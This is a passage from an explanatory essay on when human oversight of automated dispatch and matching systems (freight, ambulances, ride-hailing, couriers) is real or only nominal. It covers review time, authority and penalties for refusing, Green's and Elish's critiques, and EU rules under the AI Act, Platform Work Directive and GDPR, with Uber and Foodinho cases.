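Having people review only the exceptions saves little time if exceptions are common. Swiss officers changed about one recommendation in 30, but Schneider's planners changed one in four for tankers and two in five for drivers.

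Advice on timing is the mildest form of automation, because a person still chooses every match and the algorithm only suggests when to do the work. In the Peruvian experiment, suggested dates seemed to help most when managers had assigned the cases. Bad advice does limited damage, because staff can ignore an unrealistic date, and such a date does not take a place away from anyone else. But the service gives up the savings from planning all the matches together. A ride-hailing company would gain almost nothing from such advice, since it has to make every match within seconds.

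## When human oversight is real and when it is nominal

Dividing the work well gives people the cases where they should be most useful, but they may still be unable to do anything about them. Oversight is real only if the person could change the outcome in practice, which depends on five conditions:

- Information: the person knows, or can find out, what makes this match good or bad.
- Time: they can consider the match before it does harm.
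- Competence: they can recognise a bad match and find a better one.
- Authority: they can refuse the match, and the refusal takes effect.
- No penalty: a justified refusal does not cost them pay, promotion or their job.

If any of these is missing, the oversight is nominal. A dispatcher can have real oversight of some matches and nominal oversight of others, for example if the firm allows ten minutes to review a hazardous load and a few seconds for everything else.

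### A dispatcher who approves 300 matches an hour

Suppose a freight dispatcher approves 300 matches an hour, or one every 12 seconds. No truck moves without approval, so the firm can truthfully tell its customers that a person checks every match.

A dispatcher with twelve seconds per match has time to notice that a driver is on the sick list, but not to phone anyone. If the dispatcher makes a two-minute call for 5 per cent of the matches, the 15 calls take half an hour, leaving about six seconds for each of the other 285 matches.

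The dispatcher's information is also limited. If the screen shows only a driver, a load and a score, the dispatcher sees nothing the algorithm didn't have. Six seconds is also too short for anyone to check how a match fits into a large plan. Competence depends on experience. Someone who chose drivers for ten years may spot a bad match at once, while someone hired to press "approve" has never had to find a better one.

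The dispatcher's "refuse" button gives them less authority than it seems to if the software proposes the same match again a minute later, or if a supervisor has to confirm each refusal.

Penalties for refusing matches can be hard to see from outside the firm. Suppose a dispatcher reviews 300 matches an hour and the firm expects at least 97 per cent to be accepted. That allows nine refusals an hour, so a dispatcher who finds 15 bad matches has to let six through or miss the target. The firm can create the same pressure without a target. If a refusal needs a two-minute form and an approval needs one click, 15 refusals take half an hour while the queue grows.

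Ride-hailing drivers have worked under similar conditions. For *Working with Machines* (2015), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers. Uber gave drivers 15 seconds to accept a trip. One driver said the map was zoomed in so far that it was hard to tell whether the trip was worth taking. Drivers who refused too often risked a review or even losing access to the app.

The app did not explain its choices either. One driver refused a passenger more than ten minutes away, assuming that the system had made an error because three other drivers seemed to be much closer. It may have, but Lee and colleagues found that ratings and time logged in could also affect assignments. Another driver accepted a pick-up 17 miles away because the assignment made sense with so few drivers out. These drivers were deciding for themselves rather than overseeing the system, but an overseer with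 15 seconds and no explanation would have had the same trouble judging whether an assignment was a mistake.

A firm can test whether its dispatcher's oversight is real by occasionally inserting a match it knows is bad, and cancelling the match if the dispatcher approves it. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A dispatcher who catches 2 of 20 bad matches provides little oversight. The firm also needs to count how many good matches the dispatcher refuses, since a dispatcher who refused every match would catch all 20 bad ones.

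### Reasons for oversight that do not depend on better matches

Even if people never improved a match, a service might still need them to answer for its decisions, hear appeals, and stop the system when it fails.

If an ambulance goes to the wrong patient, the family will want someone to explain what happened and put it right. That can be someone other than the dispatcher who approved the match. The manager who bought the software, set its weights and decided how many dispatchers to employ can explain and change more than a dispatcher who clicked a button after six seconds and can say little about why the software made the recommendation.

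For similar reasons, workers need someone they can appeal to. Lee and colleagues describe a few managers in each city overseeing hundreds or thousands of drivers. The drivers had little direct contact with the company and used online forums to work out how the system behaved. A useful appeal goes to a person who can look at the records, hear the driver's account and reverse the decision.

Appeals also take much less staff time than approvals. If drivers appeal one match in 1,000 and each appeal takes 20 minutes, staff spend an average of 1.2 seconds per match, a tenth of the time the freight dispatcher spends. But drivers can appeal only problems they notice, such as a closed account or a missing payment, and they cannot see one another's offers.

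People can stop a failing system without having approved individual matches, but they need another way to run the service. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service introduced software that chose ambulances automatically. The official 1993 inquiry report describes how the software lost track of vehicles and calls piled up until staff returned to partly manual working the next day. On 4 November the system froze and its backup failed. Staff went back to paper, which they could do because they had worked that way a few days before. After five years of automated dispatch, a control room might still be able to stop the software but have no staff who could work without it.

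### How oversight can protect a bad system

Nominal oversight can do more harm than no oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms.

Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes. When critics object, it promises that a person will review every decision. The promise seems to answer the objection, so the agency goes ahead, although the reviewer catches few of the mistakes. When somebody is harmed, the agency and the vendor can both blame the reviewer. Without the promise, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

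Green would require the agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both for public review. An ambulance service, for example, could test new software with its own dispatchers on recorded calls before buying it.

Green's view of human ability is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. Staff at the child-abuse hotline caught many of the scores that were too low, and about one bail judge in ten did better than the algorithm. But the proposal is still justified because people's performance varies widely and an agency cannot know how its own staff will do without testing them. In the *Financial Times* in 2025, Green gave a more practical reason for failure: overseers have tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, 2025).

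A stronger reply is that refusing a flawed algorithm can also do harm, because the alternative is usually people deciding alone, and they may make more mistakes. If dispatchers miss 10 per cent of cardiac arrests without software and 8 per cent with it, weak oversight is a poor reason to reject the software. But the lower miss rate doesn't show that dispatchers will catch the software's errors. The agency should defend the system on its results and describe the oversight accurately.

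American policy has not settled when human oversight is real and when it is nominal. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, but doubts that it is enough to preserve accountability.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" to describe an overseer who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, and the designers and managers behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

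One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

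Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to blaming only them, since other people had designed the control room and managers had ignored a recurring blockage in the pipes for weeks. The operators had the authority to act but lacked the information they needed to act well.

An emergency dispatcher could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the software ranks a call as minor, the dispatcher approves the ranking in six seconds, and the patient dies. The record shows the dispatcher's name next to the decision, but probably not that 40 other calls were waiting or that managers had cut the night shift from three people to two.

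Human operators can also be at fault. Elish mentions the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber's safety practices. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The idea of a crumple zone is a reason to ask whether Uber, which had designed such a monotonous job, should have carried more of the blame, although it doesn't clear the driver.

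An override log can help to reveal favouritism. It can also protect a dispatcher if it records what the screen showed, how long the dispatcher had to decide and how many cases were waiting, because investigators can then assign blame according to what each person could have changed.

### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main requirements for human oversight on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, these include systems that dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or decide which emergencies they should go to first. Systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits are also classed as high-risk.

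In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explained which AI systems might count as high-risk. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The table gives some of the draft's examples.

| What the system does | Class in the draft |
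|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls by urgency and sends responders | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out key words | Not high-risk |
| Allocates shifts using punctuality, ratings and past refusals | High-risk |
| Assigns deliveries by distance | Generally not high-risk |
| Suggests busy areas that couriers can ignore without penalty | Not high-risk |

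The second example closely resembles the program that listened for cardiac arrests in Copenhagen. It is high-risk even though a person makes the decision, because the class depends on the system's purpose. The European Commission writes that a provider cannot escape the high-risk class simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. This removes one of the incentives that worry Green, which is to hire someone to press "approve" in order to avoid stricter rules.

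Whether an ordinary dispatch system counts as high-risk depends mainly on whether it uses facts about the job or facts about the worker. A haulier's system that matches drivers by distance, availability and required licences would generally fall outside the high-risk class. If it adds customer ratings or acceptance rates, it probably falls inside. Platform X's driver scores would clearly fall inside if the company operated in the EU. A system like Lyft's that weights each match by the chance that the driver accepts would probably fall inside too, if it estimates that chance from the driver's own record.

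This boundary only loosely matches the size of the harm. A distance-based rule can leave workers in one district with little work, while a small adjustment for punctuality may hardly affect anyone. But scores based on a worker's behaviour can carry over from job to job, and they are harder to notice or dispute than distance.

The Act applies less clearly to some matching systems. The migration uses on its list are lie detectors, risk assessment, the examination of applications and the identification of people. Choosing a town for a family that already has permission to stay is not obviously any of these. A program that only solves an assignment problem may not count as AI, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some traditional optimisation methods.

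### What the Act requires, and when

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

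Article 14 does not require a person to approve every match, although it does require two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. A supervisor who can override and stop an ambulance dispatch system may therefore be enough, depending on the risks. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

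These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emergency dispatch, work allocation and the other uses on the same list. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

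For systems already on the market by December 2027, the duties apply only once the design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public ambulance service could therefore run its present software for more than three years before Article 14 applies to it. A private delivery company could run its software for even longer if it doesn't change the design significantly. Dispatch companies constantly adjust their algorithms' weights, so somebody will have to decide when those adjustments add up to a significant change.

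### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is a more specific law for couriers and ride-hailing drivers. It covers automated systems that take or support decisions about platform workers, including their access to work assignments, whether or not the system counts as AI. It does not cover employers that are not digital labour platforms, even if they use similar software.

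Articles 10 and 11 contain the main rules on oversight. Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must act, which may mean changing the system or ending its use.

The software may still assign orders, but only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or make another decision that does equivalent harm. Workers have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, with written reasons for the most serious ones. They can also ask for a review, and the platform then has two weeks to reply.

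The table compares the directive with the AI Act on the five conditions.

| Condition | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Platforms regularly evaluate how decisions affect workers |
| Time | No minimum, but overseers must have "necessary support" | No minimum, but platforms must provide enough staff |
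| Competence | Necessary competence and training | Necessary competence and training |
| Authority | Power to override the output and stop the system | Power to override automated decisions |
| No penalty | No specific protection | Protection from dismissal and discipline for doing the job |

The directive gives reviewers stronger protection against penalties. A platform that dismissed a reviewer for overturning too many decisions would break the national law implementing the directive. Neither law sets a minimum review time per case. A fixed minimum would be hard to set because ten seconds may be plenty for one match and far too little for another. Without one, though, a company can comply on paper while rushing reviewers through cases.

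Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government misses that deadline, couriers there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private platform, because directives place duties on states. Until the government acts, their main protection is data-protection law.

### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract. A company that relies on the contract exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

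A ride-hailing company can therefore argue that it has to match drivers automatically because nobody could do it by hand in time. If the argument succeeds, the company can leave people out of the two-second matching cycle, but the law still requires it to provide a person whom the driver can reach afterwards.

European data-protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that human involvement counts only if the person considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee glance at each one.

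The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a dispatch recommendation might be the real decision if the dispatcher almost always follows it. To judge this, a court would need to know what the dispatcher examined and could have changed, not just how often they followed the recommendation.

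The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to ride-hailing in three judgments of 4 April 2023, two against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian company that then operated in Britain. It held that Uber's automatic matching of drivers and passengers was an automated decision with significant effects on drivers, although a lower court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. Uber therefore had to give drivers meaningful information about how the matching worked. Ola had to explain its use of earnings profiles and fraud scores.

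The finding on token involvement came in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had reviewed the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown the review was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not established what the employees were qualified to assess and the drivers had not had a chance to give their side first.

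The drivers won the case but did not get their explanation quickly. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully with the judgment on closed accounts.

Italy's data-protection authority reached similar conclusions about food delivery. In 2021, it fined Deliveroo €2.5 million and Foodinho, which runs Glovo in Italy, €2.6 million. Foodinho gave riders an "excellence" score based partly on customer feedback and their delivery record. Riders with higher scores could book shifts earlier, so those with low scores could lose the chance to work. The authority required Foodinho to give riders a way to reach a person and contest such decisions, and to check that its scores were accurate and not discriminatory.

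Three years later, in November 2024, the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in a decision covering more than 35,000 riders. It found that the company still assigned orders and ranked riders automatically without properly guaranteeing human intervention. The investigation began after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery and the company sent him an automated message saying it had closed his account.

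The Dutch courts objected that Uber could not show that its reviewers did anything useful, while the Italian authority objected that Foodinho had not given riders a proper way to obtain a review. None of the decisions required a person to approve each trip or delivery beforehand.

### Which kind of review is possible at which speed

Much of the confusion about human oversight comes from using the phrase for three activities: reviewing a match before it takes effect, reviewing it afterwards, and supervising the system as a whole.

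| Kind of oversight | What the person can change | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the match | This match | Hours or days per match, or minutes if there are few cases |
| Review after the match | Compensation, closed accounts and later matches | At any speed, if the service keeps records |
| Supervision of the system | Weights, limits and whether the system keeps running | At any speed, if alarms and a fallback exist |

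Refugee placement is slow enough for a person to properly review every match, but ride-hailing is so fast that human approval of each trip would be nominal by design. An emergency dispatcher may have time to look longer at the few cases where the software's output doesn't match the caller's description.

A service can send first and review afterwards when a match is easy to reverse, so the algorithm's speed is not the only limit on oversight. If an ambulance is 12 minutes away, the control room can send it at once, spend the next minute checking the match and divert it if necessary. The patient loses no time if the match was right. The check is less useful when the ambulance is two minutes away, and nearly useless for a ride-hailing trip once the passenger is in the car.

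Supervision has to be faster when matching is faster. A fault in a service that makes ten matches a second affects 36,000 matches in an hour. A supervisor who reads a weekly report will discover the fault too late, so the service needs automatic alarms for signs such as a sudden rise in cancellations. It also needs a simple rule to fall back on, such as "send the nearest driver".

Having staff review a sample of matches afterwards, instead of approving every match, can also make oversight real. In an eight-hour shift, the freight dispatcher approves 2,400 matches at 12 seconds each. In the same time, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each of 96 matches, or 4 per cent of the total. If the firm picks these at random, the reviewer has time to phone drivers and look at the rest of the plan, and may find a fault that affects hundreds of other matches. That review comes too late for a driver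 already on the way to a flooded yard, so the firm should still hold the few loads where a mistake would be dangerous until somebody has had enough time to check them.
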